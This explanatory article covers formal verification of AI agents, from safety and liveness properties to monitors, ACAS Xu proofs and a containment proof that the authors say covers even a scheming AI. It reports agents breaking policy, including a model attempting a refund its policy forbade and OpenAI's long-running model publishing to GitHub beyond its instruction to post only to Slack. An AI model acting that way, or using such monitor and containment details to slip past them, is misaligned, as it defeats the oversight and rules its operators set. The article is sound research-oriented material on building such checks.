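# Formal specification and verification of dynamic safety properties for AI systems

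## Safety claims about a moment and safety claims about time

Formal specification means stating what a system must do in a language precise enough for a proof, and formal verification means proving that a mathematical model of the system does it. Computer scientists developed both for ordinary programs, and researchers now apply them to AI agents, meaning language models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as a database lookup or a payment service. Some of the claims they want to prove concern a single action, while others concern everything the agent does from start to finish and need different methods.

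Two rules for a customer-service agent show the difference between a safety claim about a moment and one about time. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) takes both from the policy of a simulated online shop, where the agent can look up orders and issue refunds. The refund rule requires money to go back to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. The login rule requires the agent to confirm the customer's identity before doing anything else.

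To check the refund rule, a program compares the payment method in the agent's proposed refund call with the one on record. The check doesn't depend on anything earlier in the conversation. In one test, a scripted customer who had paid by credit card demanded the refund through PayPal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to comply, although its instructions contained the policy. Checking that one call is enough to block the refund.

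The login rule cannot be checked this way. In another test, a customer asked to return a camera and gave an order number, and the agent looked up the order without first checking the customer's identity. The lookup used the right tool and a valid order number, and the identical call would have been correct one step after an identity check. Inspecting the call alone cannot distinguish the good case from the bad one, because they differ only in what came before.

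*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) builds this division into a system that verifies an agent's plan before the agent runs it. Its "tool contracts" constrain one call at a time, for example by requiring that a payment be positive. Its "policy specifications" constrain sequences of calls. An airline's policy, for instance, allows a cancellation only after an earlier call has confirmed, for the same reservation, that the passenger has not yet flown. One example plan looks up the reservation, checks that the booking is less than a day old and cancels. It violates the policy because it never checks whether the passenger has flown.

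OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that checks on individual actions stopped being sufficient for a model that works unattended for very long periods. Each step could look acceptable while the sequence produced an outcome nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused internal access and added a monitor, a program that reads the run as it unfolds.

*SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) compares judging actions individually with tracking an agent's behaviour over a run, using 357 logs of Claude Sonnet working through 40 simulated office and technical tasks. A language-model judge that saw each action alone caught 52.6% of the violating runs in the test set, and 57.9% when it saw the three most recent actions. A monitor that tracked the most sensitive data read and the most powerful tool used so far caught 94.7%, with fewer false alarms. The comparison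 favours the monitor because it uses much the same rules that labelled the runs as violations. Those rules also take into account that an agent sent an email, but not what the email contained. The test set had only 38 violating runs, so the monitor's advantage is more credible than the exact size of that advantage.

Blocking individual unsafe steps does not make the whole task safe either. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and found that runtime guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons. In one of those studies, 94% of unsafe actions were blocked, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly because they found other unsafe routes. That result has not yet been replicated.

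### States, runs and proofs

Here, a *model* is a mathematical description of a system and its surroundings, and the language model is one part of what it describes. A *state* is everything the model records at one moment. A *transition system* consists of a set of states, the states in which the system may start, and the steps allowed from each state to the next. A *run*, which much of the literature calls a trace, is a sequence of states reached by following those steps from a starting state. Most systems have many runs, since the language model may answer differently, the customer may change the subject, or a tool may fail.

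The modeller chooses how much a state holds. For the shop agent, Kamath and colleagues record the language model's pending input, its output, the pending tool call, the tool's reply and the data that the tools store. One kind of step feeds the input to the language model, and another turns the model's output into a tool call.

A *specification* is a precise statement of what the system must do. It is *static* if one can judge it on a single state, or on one input and its output, as with the refund rule. The truth of a *dynamic claim* depends on a whole run or a set of runs, as with the login rule. *Verification* means proving that every run of the transition system satisfies the specification, whereas testing a thousand conversations provides evidence about only those thousand. The proof covers only the transition system, so if the real agent can take a step that the modeller left out, the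 proof does not apply to that step.

Whether a claim counts as static also depends on what the state records. Suppose the modeller adds a yes/no field, "customer confirmed", to every state. The login rule then becomes a condition on single states: the agent must never look up an order while the field reads "no". The field now records the part of the history that the rule depends on, and somebody has to make sure that the agent's software updates it correctly.

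### Safety and liveness

Dynamic claims divide further into two kinds, and the kind largely determines what sort of proof can work. In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977), Lamport called a claim that something will not happen a *safety property* and a claim that something must happen a *liveness property*. For an ordinary program started on correct input, "it never stops with a wrong answer" is a safety property and "it stops" is a liveness property.

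In Lamport's worked example, one process puts messages into a buffer that can hold *b* of them, and another process takes them out. The safety property is that the number of messages in the buffer always stays between 0 and *b*. Lamport called a condition that is always true during execution an *invariant*, and he proved this one by finding conditions that hold at the start and that every step preserves. The proof holds even if the computer runs one process forever and never runs the other. He had to rule out such runs to prove a liveness property, because a property like "every message is eventually read" fails if the reading process never runs.

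The exact definitions came from Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*. They treat a property P as a set of infinite runs, namely the ones that comply. A run that ends counts as infinite by repeating its last state. Write σ for a run, σᵢ for its first *i* states, and σᵢβ for those states followed by some infinite sequence β. Then:

- P is a safety property if, for every σ outside P, there is an *i* such that σᵢβ is outside P for every β.
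- P is a liveness property if, for every finite sequence of states α, there is a β such that αβ is in P.

A run that breaks a safety property does so at an "identifiable point", and nothing afterwards can undo the violation. For the login rule, that point is the first lookup without an identity check. A liveness property is one that some continuation of the run could still satisfy, no matter what has happened so far. "Every customer eventually gets an answer" is an example, because even after ten thousand steps without an answer, one may still come on the next step.

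Adding a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. "Every customer gets an answer within ten steps" is a safety property because ten steps without an answer violate it, whatever happens later. Most people who say "eventually" have some deadline in mind. *Safety and Liveness Properties*, an introduction for software engineers, illustrates this with a brunch invitation that arrives ten days later.

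Many claims mix the two classes. "The release stays on hold until a reviewer approves it, and a reviewer does approve it" combines a safety property (the release never leaves hold before approval) with a liveness property (approval comes). Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For any property P, let P̄ be the set of runs whose every finite opening stretch can be continued to a run in P. P̄ is a safety property. Let L contain every run except those in P̄ but not in P. The runs in both P̄ and L are then exactly the runs in P. L is a liveness property because every finite stretch α has a continuation in L. If some continuation of α is in P, that continuation is also in L. If none is, every continuation of α is outside P̄ and therefore in L.

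The split is useful because the halves call for different arguments. An invariant proves the safety half, while the liveness half needs a measure of progress, typically a quantity that keeps falling but cannot fall forever. A monitor can block a lookup attempted before login, but a finite run alone cannot show that an approval with no deadline will never come. He and colleagues argue for verifying the plan before execution partly because the verifier can then check that the plan contains the actions the policy will require later.

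Everyday talk of AI "safety" covers both classes. People who want a safe agent want it never to leak a password, and they also want it to stop after someone tells it to. An agent that does nothing leaks no passwords, but it is no use if its job is to raise the alarm. Researchers also use the word broadly. Dantas and colleagues define a safety property as any formula in a temporal logic, the family of logics with operators such as "always" and "eventually", which includes liveness properties. They consider only finite plans, so an "eventually" that is still unmet when the plan ends has failed. The broad usage causes problems only when someone has to choose a method of proof. From here on, "safety property" has the formal sense and "safety claim" the everyday one.

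### An agent that deploys code

The following example is invented for illustration, and so are all its numbers. An agent deploys code, which means that it puts changed software into live service. Normally a person must approve each change, and an automatic check enforces this. For an urgent task, the staff can switch the check off. The model has three states:

- N (normal): the approval check is on.
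- E (exception): the check is off for an urgent task.
- B (breach): the agent has made an irreversible change without approval.

The agent starts in N. Each step of the model is one task, with these probabilities:

| State before the task | N after it | E after it | B after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0 |
| E | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The zero in the top row reflects the assumption that no unapproved change gets through while the check is on. The bottom row makes B permanent. Later repairs don't bring the agent back to N, because B records that the change happened.

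Real agents have taken steps of this kind. OpenAI told its long-running model to post the results of a public benchmark only to Slack, but the model also opened a public request on the code-sharing site GitHub. The company closed the request quickly, but other participants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cite it. *V&V takes on OpenAI's long-horizon incidents* (2026), a post by a verification engineer, points out that OpenAI's published rules for its models already covered the case, since a model should ask before a costly or irreversible action when its instructions are ambiguous. Like the login rule, this rule specifies the order of events. OpenAI's public test suite has 47 prompts for the general clause on whose instructions prevail and none for the two clauses on confirming before an irreversible action, though the company says it measures agents' behaviour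 with internal tests.

Dhodapkar and Pishori also use a permanent state. They fitted a chain of five risk levels to 285 of their logs and made "violated" a level the agent cannot leave, reasoning that "You cannot unleak data or unsend an email." Their record of the data the agent has seen and the tools it has used can only grow, whereas the invented agent can go back from E to N.

Four claims about the invented agent will recur:

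- *B is never reached.* No run ever enters B.
- *Every exception ends.* Whenever the agent is in E, it is in N at some later time.
- *Exceptions eventually stop for good.* From some task onward, the agent is in N and stays there.
- *The agent is back to normal within five tasks.* Whenever the agent enters E, one of the next five tasks returns it to N.

"B is never reached" is a safety property that is easy to check, because the current state shows whether the run has broken it. The five-task claim is also a safety property, but checking it requires a counter.

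The other two claims are liveness properties, and they are easy to confuse. In a run that alternates between N and E for ever, every exception ends but new ones keep occurring. *Safety and Liveness Properties* gives a parallel from scheduling: if new tasks arrive fast enough, workers may eventually get to every task and still never empty the queue. The claim that exceptions eventually stop does imply that each one ends, because once the agent is in N for good, every earlier exception has ended. Logicians call a claim of the form "from some point on, this holds for ever" *persistence*.

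The wording "is in N and stays there" excludes runs stuck in B, which have no further exceptions but would not count as successes. The table shows that once the agent moves from E to B, the exception will never end. "Every exception ends" is still a liveness property, because Alpern and Schneider's definition covers all sequences of states, including ones this agent cannot produce. Whether a claim is a safety or liveness property therefore does not depend on the system it is applied to.

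### Two senses of normalisation

Claims that a system returns to normal are often called "normalisation" claims, but the word has no single settled meaning in formal methods. In rewriting theory, for example, it means reducing an expression until no rule simplifies it further. Two other senses matter for systems that run over time, and they need separate names.

*Return to normal* means that if the system leaves its normal condition, which is defined in advance, it returns within a stated time. The five-task claim is an example.

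*Norm drift* occurs when repeated departures from a standard change how people judge later departures. Suppose staff may switch off the approval check for urgent tasks, and at first "urgent" means the service is down. The exceptions go well. Some months later a missed deadline counts as urgent, and later still an impatient customer does. By then the check is off for most of the week, although each decision met the standard in use at the time. The three-state model cannot represent this, because its probabilities never change and no state records what currently counts as urgent. Dhodapkar and Pishori use "safety drift" to mean something different, a series of individually harmless steps that together violate a fixed standard, such as reading a confidential file, summarising it and emailing the summary outside the company.

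The two senses can also interfere with each other. If the staff come to regard a switched-off check as normal and redefine N to match, the agent will pass the five-task test more easily even though its behaviour has not improved.

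## Deciding whether a static specification is enough

A static specification can express much of what people want from an agent. The simplest kind sets type and range limits, such as requiring a refund to be a positive number no larger than the price the customer paid. A *precondition* must hold before an operation starts, and a *postcondition* must hold when it ends. Before a refund, the order must exist, and afterwards the shop's balance must have fallen by exactly the amount refunded. A postcondition compares two states, but it is still static because they are the input and output of one operation. Permissions are also static if they depend only on who wants to do what, as when an agent may read the order table but not change it.

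Static conditions also suit a system's configuration. *Designing Software with Complex Configurations* (Cunha, 2024) defines a configuration as the parameters that stay constant for a while, often for the system's whole life. An agent's configuration would include the tools it can call and the accounts it can log in to. Checking these once, before the agent starts, is enough only if the agent cannot change them while it runs.

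### Conditions on a neural network

A static condition on a neural network has the same simple form but is much harder to check. Let *f* be the function that the network computes, X a set of inputs and ψ a condition on the output. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give the general claim as

∀x ∈ X: ψ(f(x)).

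The most widely studied instance is *local robustness*. For an image x₀ that the network correctly classifies as *c*, X contains every image within distance ε of x₀, and ψ requires the network to classify each of them as *c*.

A verifier searches for an x in X that makes ψ false, and proves the condition by showing that none exists. Most leading tools do this by *bound propagation*, which starts from the range of each input and computes, layer by layer, ranges that must contain the network's intermediate and final values. These ranges are hard to keep tight. Suppose x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, one layer computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, and the next layer adds the two. The result is 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2. A method that treats y₁ and y₂ as independent adds their separate ranges, each from −2 to 2, and gets a range of −4 to 4. It therefore cannot prove that the result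 stays below 3, even though the result never exceeds 2.

Better methods track how each value depends on the original inputs. If the ranges are still too loose, the verifier splits X into pieces and checks each one. The number of pieces can grow exponentially. For networks of ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero, the problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids such growth in the worst case.

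An annual competition tests how well the tools work in practice. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of problems, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports eleven teams and 30 sets. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track, proving 1,982 conditions and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The runner-up was a verifier that two researchers built in two months with Claude Code.

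The largest network in the 2026 round was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The winner proved all 18 conditions on it, though some let only a single pixel change. On two vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each, it proved 123 of 200 conditions. The people who set that problem had removed the easy images first, so the two rates are not comparable, but size is clearly not the only obstacle. Another tool reported proofs of all 200. That result deserves some suspicion because the set contains few, if any, false conditions that could expose a faulty verifier. Elsewhere in the competition, one tool gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

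For language, the competition has 1,080 conditions on two tiny text classifiers, one of which recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. Each condition covers a sentence and its paraphrases, encoded as points in a 30-dimensional space. It requires the classifier to give the same classification everywhere in the smallest box around those points. The winner proved 418 conditions and refuted 662. A refutation means that some point in the box gets the wrong class, but the point may not correspond to any sentence a person could write.

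Results for language models themselves are much weaker. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests whether GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, still predicts the same next token (word piece) when the numbers that encode the prompt change slightly. For changes within a radius of 0.002, the method certified 20 of 50 prompts. It multiplies its error estimate by a safety factor of 2, chosen because no certificate was wrong in 450 tests at that setting. The certificates therefore rest partly on testing.

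Brute force cannot verify a claim about every possible prompt. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that a verifier that can only query the model may have to try every input. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are about 4 × 10³⁷ prompts of eight tokens. They conclude that verification needs a set of inputs with a compact description, such as a grammar. For the language models now used as agents, it is therefore far more practical to enforce a static condition on each output, as with the refund rule, than to prove that the network always satisfies it.

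### Two histories that end in the same state

The rule "pay only after approval" fails as a static condition for the same reason as the login rule. Suppose an agent handles invoices, and the model records only the current invoice and the agent's pending call. When the agent calls the payment tool, the recorded state is the same whether or not a manager has approved the invoice. Any condition on that state therefore allows both approved and unapproved payments or blocks both.

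To test whether a static specification is enough, an analyst can look for two histories that were both acceptable until their last step and end in the same recorded state. If only one of them breaks the rule at that step, no condition on single states can express the rule.

For safety properties, the test also works in the other direction. If no such pair exists, the static condition to check is that the system never enters a state in which some history first breaks the rule, because a run breaks the rule exactly when it enters one of those states.

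The words "until their last step" are necessary. Suppose engineers could undo a breach by the code-deploying agent, returning it from B to N. The histories N, E, N and N, E, B, N would then end in the same state, but only the first would satisfy "B is never reached". Even so, "the state is not B" works as a condition on every state, because the second history broke the rule one step earlier and no acceptable history ends in B.

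### Recording the missing history

The standard remedy is to add a *history variable*, a field that records something about the past of the run without affecting what the system does. The "customer confirmed" field used for the login rule is an example. For the invoice agent, the field "approved" starts as false and becomes true when the manager approves. The invariant to prove is that approved = true whenever the pending call is a payment.

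A single yes/no field is often too crude. Applying the same test again reveals what else the state has to record, as in these invented histories:

| Acceptable history | Unacceptable history | What the state must also record |
|---|---|---|
| Manager approves invoice A; agent pays A | Manager approves invoice B; agent pays A | Which invoice the manager approved |
| Manager approves A at $900; agent pays $900 | Manager approves A at $100; supplier raises it to $900; agent pays $900 | The approved amount |
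| Manager approves A; agent pays A | Manager approves A; agent pays A twice | Whether the agent has already used the approval |

None of this helps if a forged email can set "approved" to true, because the invariant will hold even when the agent pays an invoice that nobody approved.

In general, a history variable of this kind is the current mode of a *finite automaton*, a machine with finitely many modes that reads the run one state at a time and changes mode according to what it reads. For a single invoice, the payment automaton has three modes. It starts in "waiting" and moves to "approved" when the manager approves. If the agent pays before then, the automaton moves to "bad" and stays there. The automaton recognises *bad beginnings*, the finite initial parts of a run that violate the property however the run continues.

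To use the automaton in a proof, we run it alongside the system. Let *s* be the system's state, *q* the automaton's mode and δ the function that gives its next mode. The combined system starts in (s₀, δ(q₀, s₀)), where s₀ is a starting state and q₀ the automaton's first mode. When the system steps from s to s′, the pair moves from (s, q) to (s′, δ(q, s′)). The original system satisfies the property exactly when no reachable pair has the mode "bad", so a claim about whole runs can be proved as an invariant of the combined system.

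The deploying agent's five-task claim needs seven modes: one for when no exception is open, five that count the tasks left before the deadline, and "bad". Entering E from N sets the count to five, each later task that ends outside N lowers it by one, and returning to N clears it. If the count would fall to zero, the automaton moves to "bad".

A safety property is *regular* if a finite automaton can recognise the partial runs that violate it. "The agent never makes more payments than it has received approvals" is not regular if the number of unused approvals has no limit, because the automaton would need a separate state for each possible number. Adding a counter still turns the property into an invariant, but the combined system then has infinitely many states, and a tool that visits them one by one will never finish.

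### Why liveness resists the remedy

By Alpern and Schneider's definition, every finite beginning of a run has some continuation that satisfies a given liveness property. A liveness property therefore has no bad beginnings for the automaton to recognise, and a more elaborate history variable does not help. Suppose a run violated the property exactly when some history variable took a forbidden value. A violating run would reach such a value after finitely many steps, and so would every other run with the same beginning. Every continuation of that beginning would then violate the property, which contradicts the definition. The only exception is a property that no sequence of states violates.

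Adding a field "open" that is true during an exception does not let a static specification express the claim that every exception ends. If the specification forbids states where open = true, it bans exceptions altogether. If it allows them, a run that stays in E forever never enters a forbidden state, so the specification accepts it.

One of Cunha's examples contains both kinds of claim. In it, computers on a network exchange messages to build a tree of links that connects them all. "If the protocol has finished, the links form a tree" is a condition on single states. "The protocol finishes" is a liveness property, and Cunha has to assume that the system does not idle for ever while messages are waiting in order to verify it. With five computers, the checking tool took more than four minutes to check the first claim and around twenty to check the second.

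### ACAS Xu

Static conditions can also fail because they describe the wrong thing. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers computed a huge table of advice, then compressed it by a factor of 1,000 into 45 small neural networks with 300 neurons each. Once a second, one network receives the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and both speeds. It scores five possible advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system issues the one with the lowest score. Which network runs depends on the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude and on the previous advisory, a piece of history that the designers chose to record.

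In 2017 Katz and colleagues, who developed the early verifier Reluplex, stated ten properties of these networks. The third requires a turn if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Let X₃ be the set of such inputs, and write COC for "clear of conflict" and WL, WR, SL and SR for the weak and strong turns. The property is then

∀x ∈ X₃: f_COC(x) > min(f_WL(x), f_WR(x), f_SL(x), f_SR(x)).

Verification originally took between seconds and days, and some runs never finished. Ladner and colleagues report that in the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 combinations of property and network, each within 116 seconds. The tools proved the property in 139 combinations and refuted it in 47, so some of the static conditions are false for some of the networks.

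Even a full set of proofs would leave the main question open, because each property concerns one call to one network. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) calls such properties *open-loop*. It examines the *closed-loop* system, in which each advisory changes the aircraft's course and so affects the next input. It tests the claim that the aircraft never come within 500 feet of each other horizontally while at the same altitude. One can judge that condition from a single state of the two aircraft, so it is as static in form as the third property. But whether the aircraft ever violate it depends on how they move and on the whole series of advisories.

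Bak and Tran made five assumptions, most of them favourable to the system: the intruder flies straight at constant speed, the drone's speed is also constant, turns follow the advised rate exactly, the sensors are perfect, and the drone obeys every advisory at once. They also checked for collisions only once a second.

Their method works backwards from the collision. They divided all the collision states into 1,267,200 small cells and calculated, for each cell, where the aircraft could have been one second earlier. To check which of those earlier positions would have led to the collision, they rounded them to a grid and ran the networks on the grid points. They repeated this, second by second, until no earlier position remained or the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, which is outside the system's range and therefore a legitimate start.

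The search usually found a collision in less than a minute. Rounding could have caused these collisions, so Bak and Tran replayed the encounters on the original networks, and the aircraft still collided. In one case, a fast intruder approached a slow drone. The system advised a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the drone was too slow to get clear. In another, the drone was already moving away from the intruder's path and the system turned it back. In a third, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, just as an input angle jumped from −π to π. Bak and Tran consider that jump a strong candidate for the cause.

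Random simulation would have had little chance of finding some of these cases. When the aircraft were also converging in altitude, 1.5 million simulated encounters produced 0.07 collisions on average.

The generous assumptions strengthen the negative result, because a system that hits a predictable intruder even with perfect sensors is not safe in general. The system tested was an early prototype, however. Bak and Tran also proved, in about 32 minutes, that the aircraft never collide when the drone flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, but the same assumptions weaken this positive result. The proof applies only to a version of the system that rounds its inputs, and only to intruders that fly straight. At 964 feet per second, just below that range, they found a collision in the original system.

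In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) warn that analysing a learned component alone can overlook risks from its interactions with the rest of the system, and they recommend analysing the whole system before the component. Some later work analyses the two together by building the equations of motion into the network under test, so that an ordinary network verifier can check that the system never leaves a set of safe states. On one such set of problems in the 2026 competition, three tools settled all twelve queries, proving six and refuting six. Those problems are small control tasks with two to six state variables, whereas ACAS Xu switches between 45 networks, and the competition's 186 ACAS Xu queries still concern the networks alone.

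### Adding time to a static language

Alloy, a language for specifying software designs, illustrates the extra work needed to express time in a static notation. An Alloy model consists of sets and relations, and a tool called the Analyzer searches for counterexamples up to a size the user chooses. *Alloy meets TLA+* (Macedo and Cunha, 2016) describes the language as "inherently static" and uses a hotel's door locks to explain the workaround that users adopted.

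The hotel front desk issues a new key card to each guest, but it has no connection to the locks. A lock is updated only when someone first uses a new key, and it rejects older keys from then on. The claim is that nobody enters an occupied room except its registered guests. To express this, the modeller adds an ordered set called Time and attaches a time to every field that can change. Each action becomes a relation between one time and the next. In simplified form, the claim is then `all t: Time | enter[t] implies registered[t]`.

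The Analyzer finds a counterexample in which a guest checks out, a second guest checks in, and the first guest gets back into the room because the second has not yet used the new key. Macedo and Cunha repair the model by assuming that guests go to their room immediately after checking in. When they translate the model into TLA+, they need to express "this guest has just checked in". They do this without a history variable, because the current state is enough to identify such a guest. The guest is the room's only occupant and holds the last key that the desk issued, but the lock has not yet registered that key.

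Explicit time has two drawbacks. The counterexample needs five instants, so a user who allows only four will miss it and may believe that the locks are safe. With liveness properties, the Analyzer can report a false violation, because an event due at the sixth instant appears never to happen if the trace stops at the fifth. Users avoid this by considering only traces whose last state loops back to an earlier one, since a loop describes an infinite run with finitely many states.

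An extension called Electrum added time to the language itself. *Simulation under Arbitrary Temporal Logic Constraints* (Brunel, Chemouil and colleagues, 2019) uses a version in which the keyword `var` marks whatever can change, and the hotel claim, again simplified, becomes `always (enter implies registered)`. Alloy 6, released in 2021, adopted this approach. It also has operators that refer to the past, so the modeller can write the invoice rule as `always (pay implies once approve)` without maintaining a history variable. The search usually still has a limit on trace length. Brunel and colleagues checked the hotel example for traces of up to ten steps, so they would have missed a counterexample that needs eleven.

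## Modelling an AI system as states and transitions

Even with a notation that can express time, the modeller has to decide what the transition system contains. Four choices largely determine how useful a proof is: where the system ends, what a state records, what counts as one step, and how to represent the language model, whose behaviour nobody can fully describe.

### Where the system ends

In *Modeling Adversaries with TLA+*, Wayne divides a model into the *machine*, which the designers control, and the *world*, which they do not. For the invented agent that deploys code, the machine is the language model and the software that runs it and enforces the approval check. The staff who switch the check off belong to the world. A model without them would have no step from N to E, and so no exceptions.

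What the model must include depends on the claim being verified. For "The agent never deploys without approval", it needs to include only the agent's software and a record of approvals. For "No deployment takes the service down", it must also include the service and everything the service relies on. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that without a model of the world, one can verify only how outputs relate to inputs, whereas people often care about outcomes.

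The modeller must also decide what the world may do. Anything the model forbids it to do becomes an assumption of the proof.

### What a state records and what counts as a step

For an agent built on a language model, Dantas and colleagues suggest recording the task's progress, the agent's memory and its past tool calls in each state. Yes/no facts such as "authenticated" or "budget exceeded" then describe the state. Some models keep only these facts, so a model with ten of them has at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states, however long the conversation gets.

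When a state records only a few facts, different situations can look the same. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt et al., 2025) discusses a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The facts "stove on" and "robot in kitchen" cannot express this rule, because they have the same values after one minute away as after eleven. The state must also include the time since the robot left.

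The size of a step matters too. In the deployment example, one step is a whole task, and the table gives probability 0 to a step from N to B. This assumes that nobody changes the setting during a task. If the staff switched the check off halfway through, the agent could then make an irreversible change without approval, beginning the task in N and ending it in B. A finer model, with separate steps for switching the check on or off, requesting approval and deploying, would not need this assumption, but it would have many more runs to check.

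*Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) makes these choices for systems in which one agent delegates work to others. It uses one model for the whole system and another for a single task, so that someone can add a task state without redesigning the system model.

Their *host agent model* describes the agent that deals with the user. It has eight parts:

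- the other agents;
- all external entities, meaning those agents plus tools;
- the possible user tasks;
- a registry of what each entity can do;
- a core, containing the language model, that works out what the user wants;
- an orchestrator that schedules the work;
- a communication layer;
- a state space that covers network activity and the status of every sub-task.

If a user asks the system to "create a budget and invest $1,000", the language model draws up a graph of sub-tasks. One agent gathers market data, another calculates the risk and a third makes the investment. An arrow between two sub-tasks means that one must wait for the other. Allegrini and colleagues state 16 temporal properties of this model. One is that no sub-task starts before the sub-tasks it depends on have finished.

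The *task lifecycle model* follows a single sub-task through eleven states, from "created" to "completed", "error" or "cancelled". A function δ takes the current state and an event, such as a timeout, and returns the next state. δ is deterministic even though language models are not, because the unpredictability is in which events occur. The model limits the possible responses to a failed tool call to a retry, a fallback to another agent, cancellation or a final error, but it does not predict whether the call will fail. Three of the model's 14 properties refer to the sub-task's previous state, which the model does not record, so checking them on single states requires adding the previous state as a history variable.

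Allegrini and colleagues based both models on the published protocols for connecting agents to tools and to each other. They did not derive models from an agent's code, which they leave to future work. A proof of the 30 properties would therefore apply to the design, but would not show that a particular product follows it.

### Three ways to represent the AI

The language model is the hardest part to represent, because it has no readable rules from which to derive its steps. Researchers have used three approaches:

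| Representation of the AI | What a proof covers | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|---|
| A source that may emit any permitted action | Every possible AI behind the same interface | Every external effect passes through that interface |
| Probabilities estimated from logs | How likely a violation is if the agent behaves as it did in the logs | The current state is enough to predict the next one, and the probabilities do not change |
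| The actual network, coupled to a model of its surroundings | That network in those surroundings | The network stays the same, and the model includes everything the surroundings can do |

### An AI that may do anything

An agent acts through a *framework*, ordinary software that receives the language model's output and carries out the requested action. Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, prove claims about the framework and assume almost nothing about the AI. They use Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and declare the call to the AI as a method with no body. The declaration specifies only that the method returns a value of type Action, so the proof has to hold for every such value.

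They describe the framework as a *labelled transition system*

T = (S, A, E, s⁰, →).

S is the set of states, A is the set of actions the AI may emit, and s⁰ is the starting state. E is the set of *boundary events*, the effects that the framework lets through to the outside world, such as reading a file. The arrow means that when the AI emits action *a* in state *s*, the framework may emit event *e* and move to state *s′*. There must be at least one such step for every combination of state and action. Otherwise, if the framework had no rule for some action, no infinite run would contain that action, and a theorem about infinite runs would not cover that case.

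The safety policy is a condition Π(s, a, e, s′) on each step, for example that every file the agent reads is inside its workspace. If the framework rejects an action, the event is "no effect". The policy therefore applies to what leaves the framework, regardless of what the AI requested.

Moon and Varshney use two such systems. The abstract system M is a simple description of safe behaviour, and the concrete system I describes how the framework operates. They verify M directly and then prove a *refinement*, which means that every step of I matches a permitted step of M. This requires a relation R between the states of the two systems and a relation Q between their events. Three conditions must hold:

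1. R relates the two starting states.
2. Suppose R relates a state of M to a state of I, and I takes a step on action *a*. Then M can also take a step on *a*, such that Q relates the two events and R relates the two new states.
3. For every such pair of steps, if M's step satisfies M's policy, then I's step satisfies I's policy.

Suppose a framework stores the whole conversation, a retry counter and a list of the files read so far, while M stores only the list. R relates two states if their lists agree. When the AI asks for a password file outside the workspace, the framework refuses, and M matches this with its own "no effect" step. If a bug made the framework open files before checking where they are, M would have no matching step, so the second condition would fail and Dafny would reject the proof.

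By the soundness theorem, if M satisfies its policy at every step for every sequence of actions, and I refines M, then I satisfies its policy at every step, whatever the AI does. The proof starts from any run of I. The first refinement condition relates the starting states, and the second gives, for each step of I, a matching step of M on the same action. Together these steps form a run of M with the actions that the AI chose. M satisfies its policy at every step of that run, so by the third condition I satisfies its own policy at every matching step. The proof doesn't depend on why the AI chose its actions, so it holds for a scheming AI as well as a confused one.

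Moon and Varshney apply the theorem to PocketFlow, a very small framework for building agents as graphs. The AI can take four kinds of action. The policy lets the agent read files only inside a chosen folder, call only approved tools, and take no more than a fixed number of steps. Dafny checked the proof for each path through the graph in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds, and its compiler translated the verified code into runnable Python.

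Claude models wrote the specifications and proofs. A model that can see the code may write a specification that just redescribes it, so the step that produces the policy is given the interface but not the implementation. The pipeline also deliberately damages each proof, once by removing most of its invariant and once by inserting a plausible error. If Dafny accepts a damaged version, the pipeline sends the proof back for repair.

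The theorem covers only modelled events. Extending it to a deployed agent requires assuming that every external effect available to the agent passes through the modelled interface, an assumption Moon and Varshney call *effect exclusivity*. If the agent can open a network connection directly from Python, or exploit a flaw in the operating system, the proof does not cover what happens next. Moon and Varshney therefore recommend running the agent in a sandbox as well. The guarantee also depends on the correctness of the policy, Dafny's verifier and compiler, and the code that turns the AI's raw output into an Action.

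The guarantee is more useful when the interface is narrow. If one of the permitted actions is "run this shell command", a single action can do almost anything, and the policy can rule out very little. Moon and Varshney use only four kinds of action and have not yet tried a production framework with dozens. The proof also does not cover whether a permitted message is truthful.

Because the policy applies to each step, the theorem yields only safety properties. An AI that emits only rejected actions complies with the policy but never finishes a task, so a liveness claim that depends on the AI's cooperation cannot hold for an unconstrained source. For the deploying agent, even the safety property "B is never reached" fails, because the agent can make an irreversible change once the check is off. The counterexample N, E, B suggests removing irreversible changes from the agent's interface while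 the check is off.

### Probabilities estimated from logs

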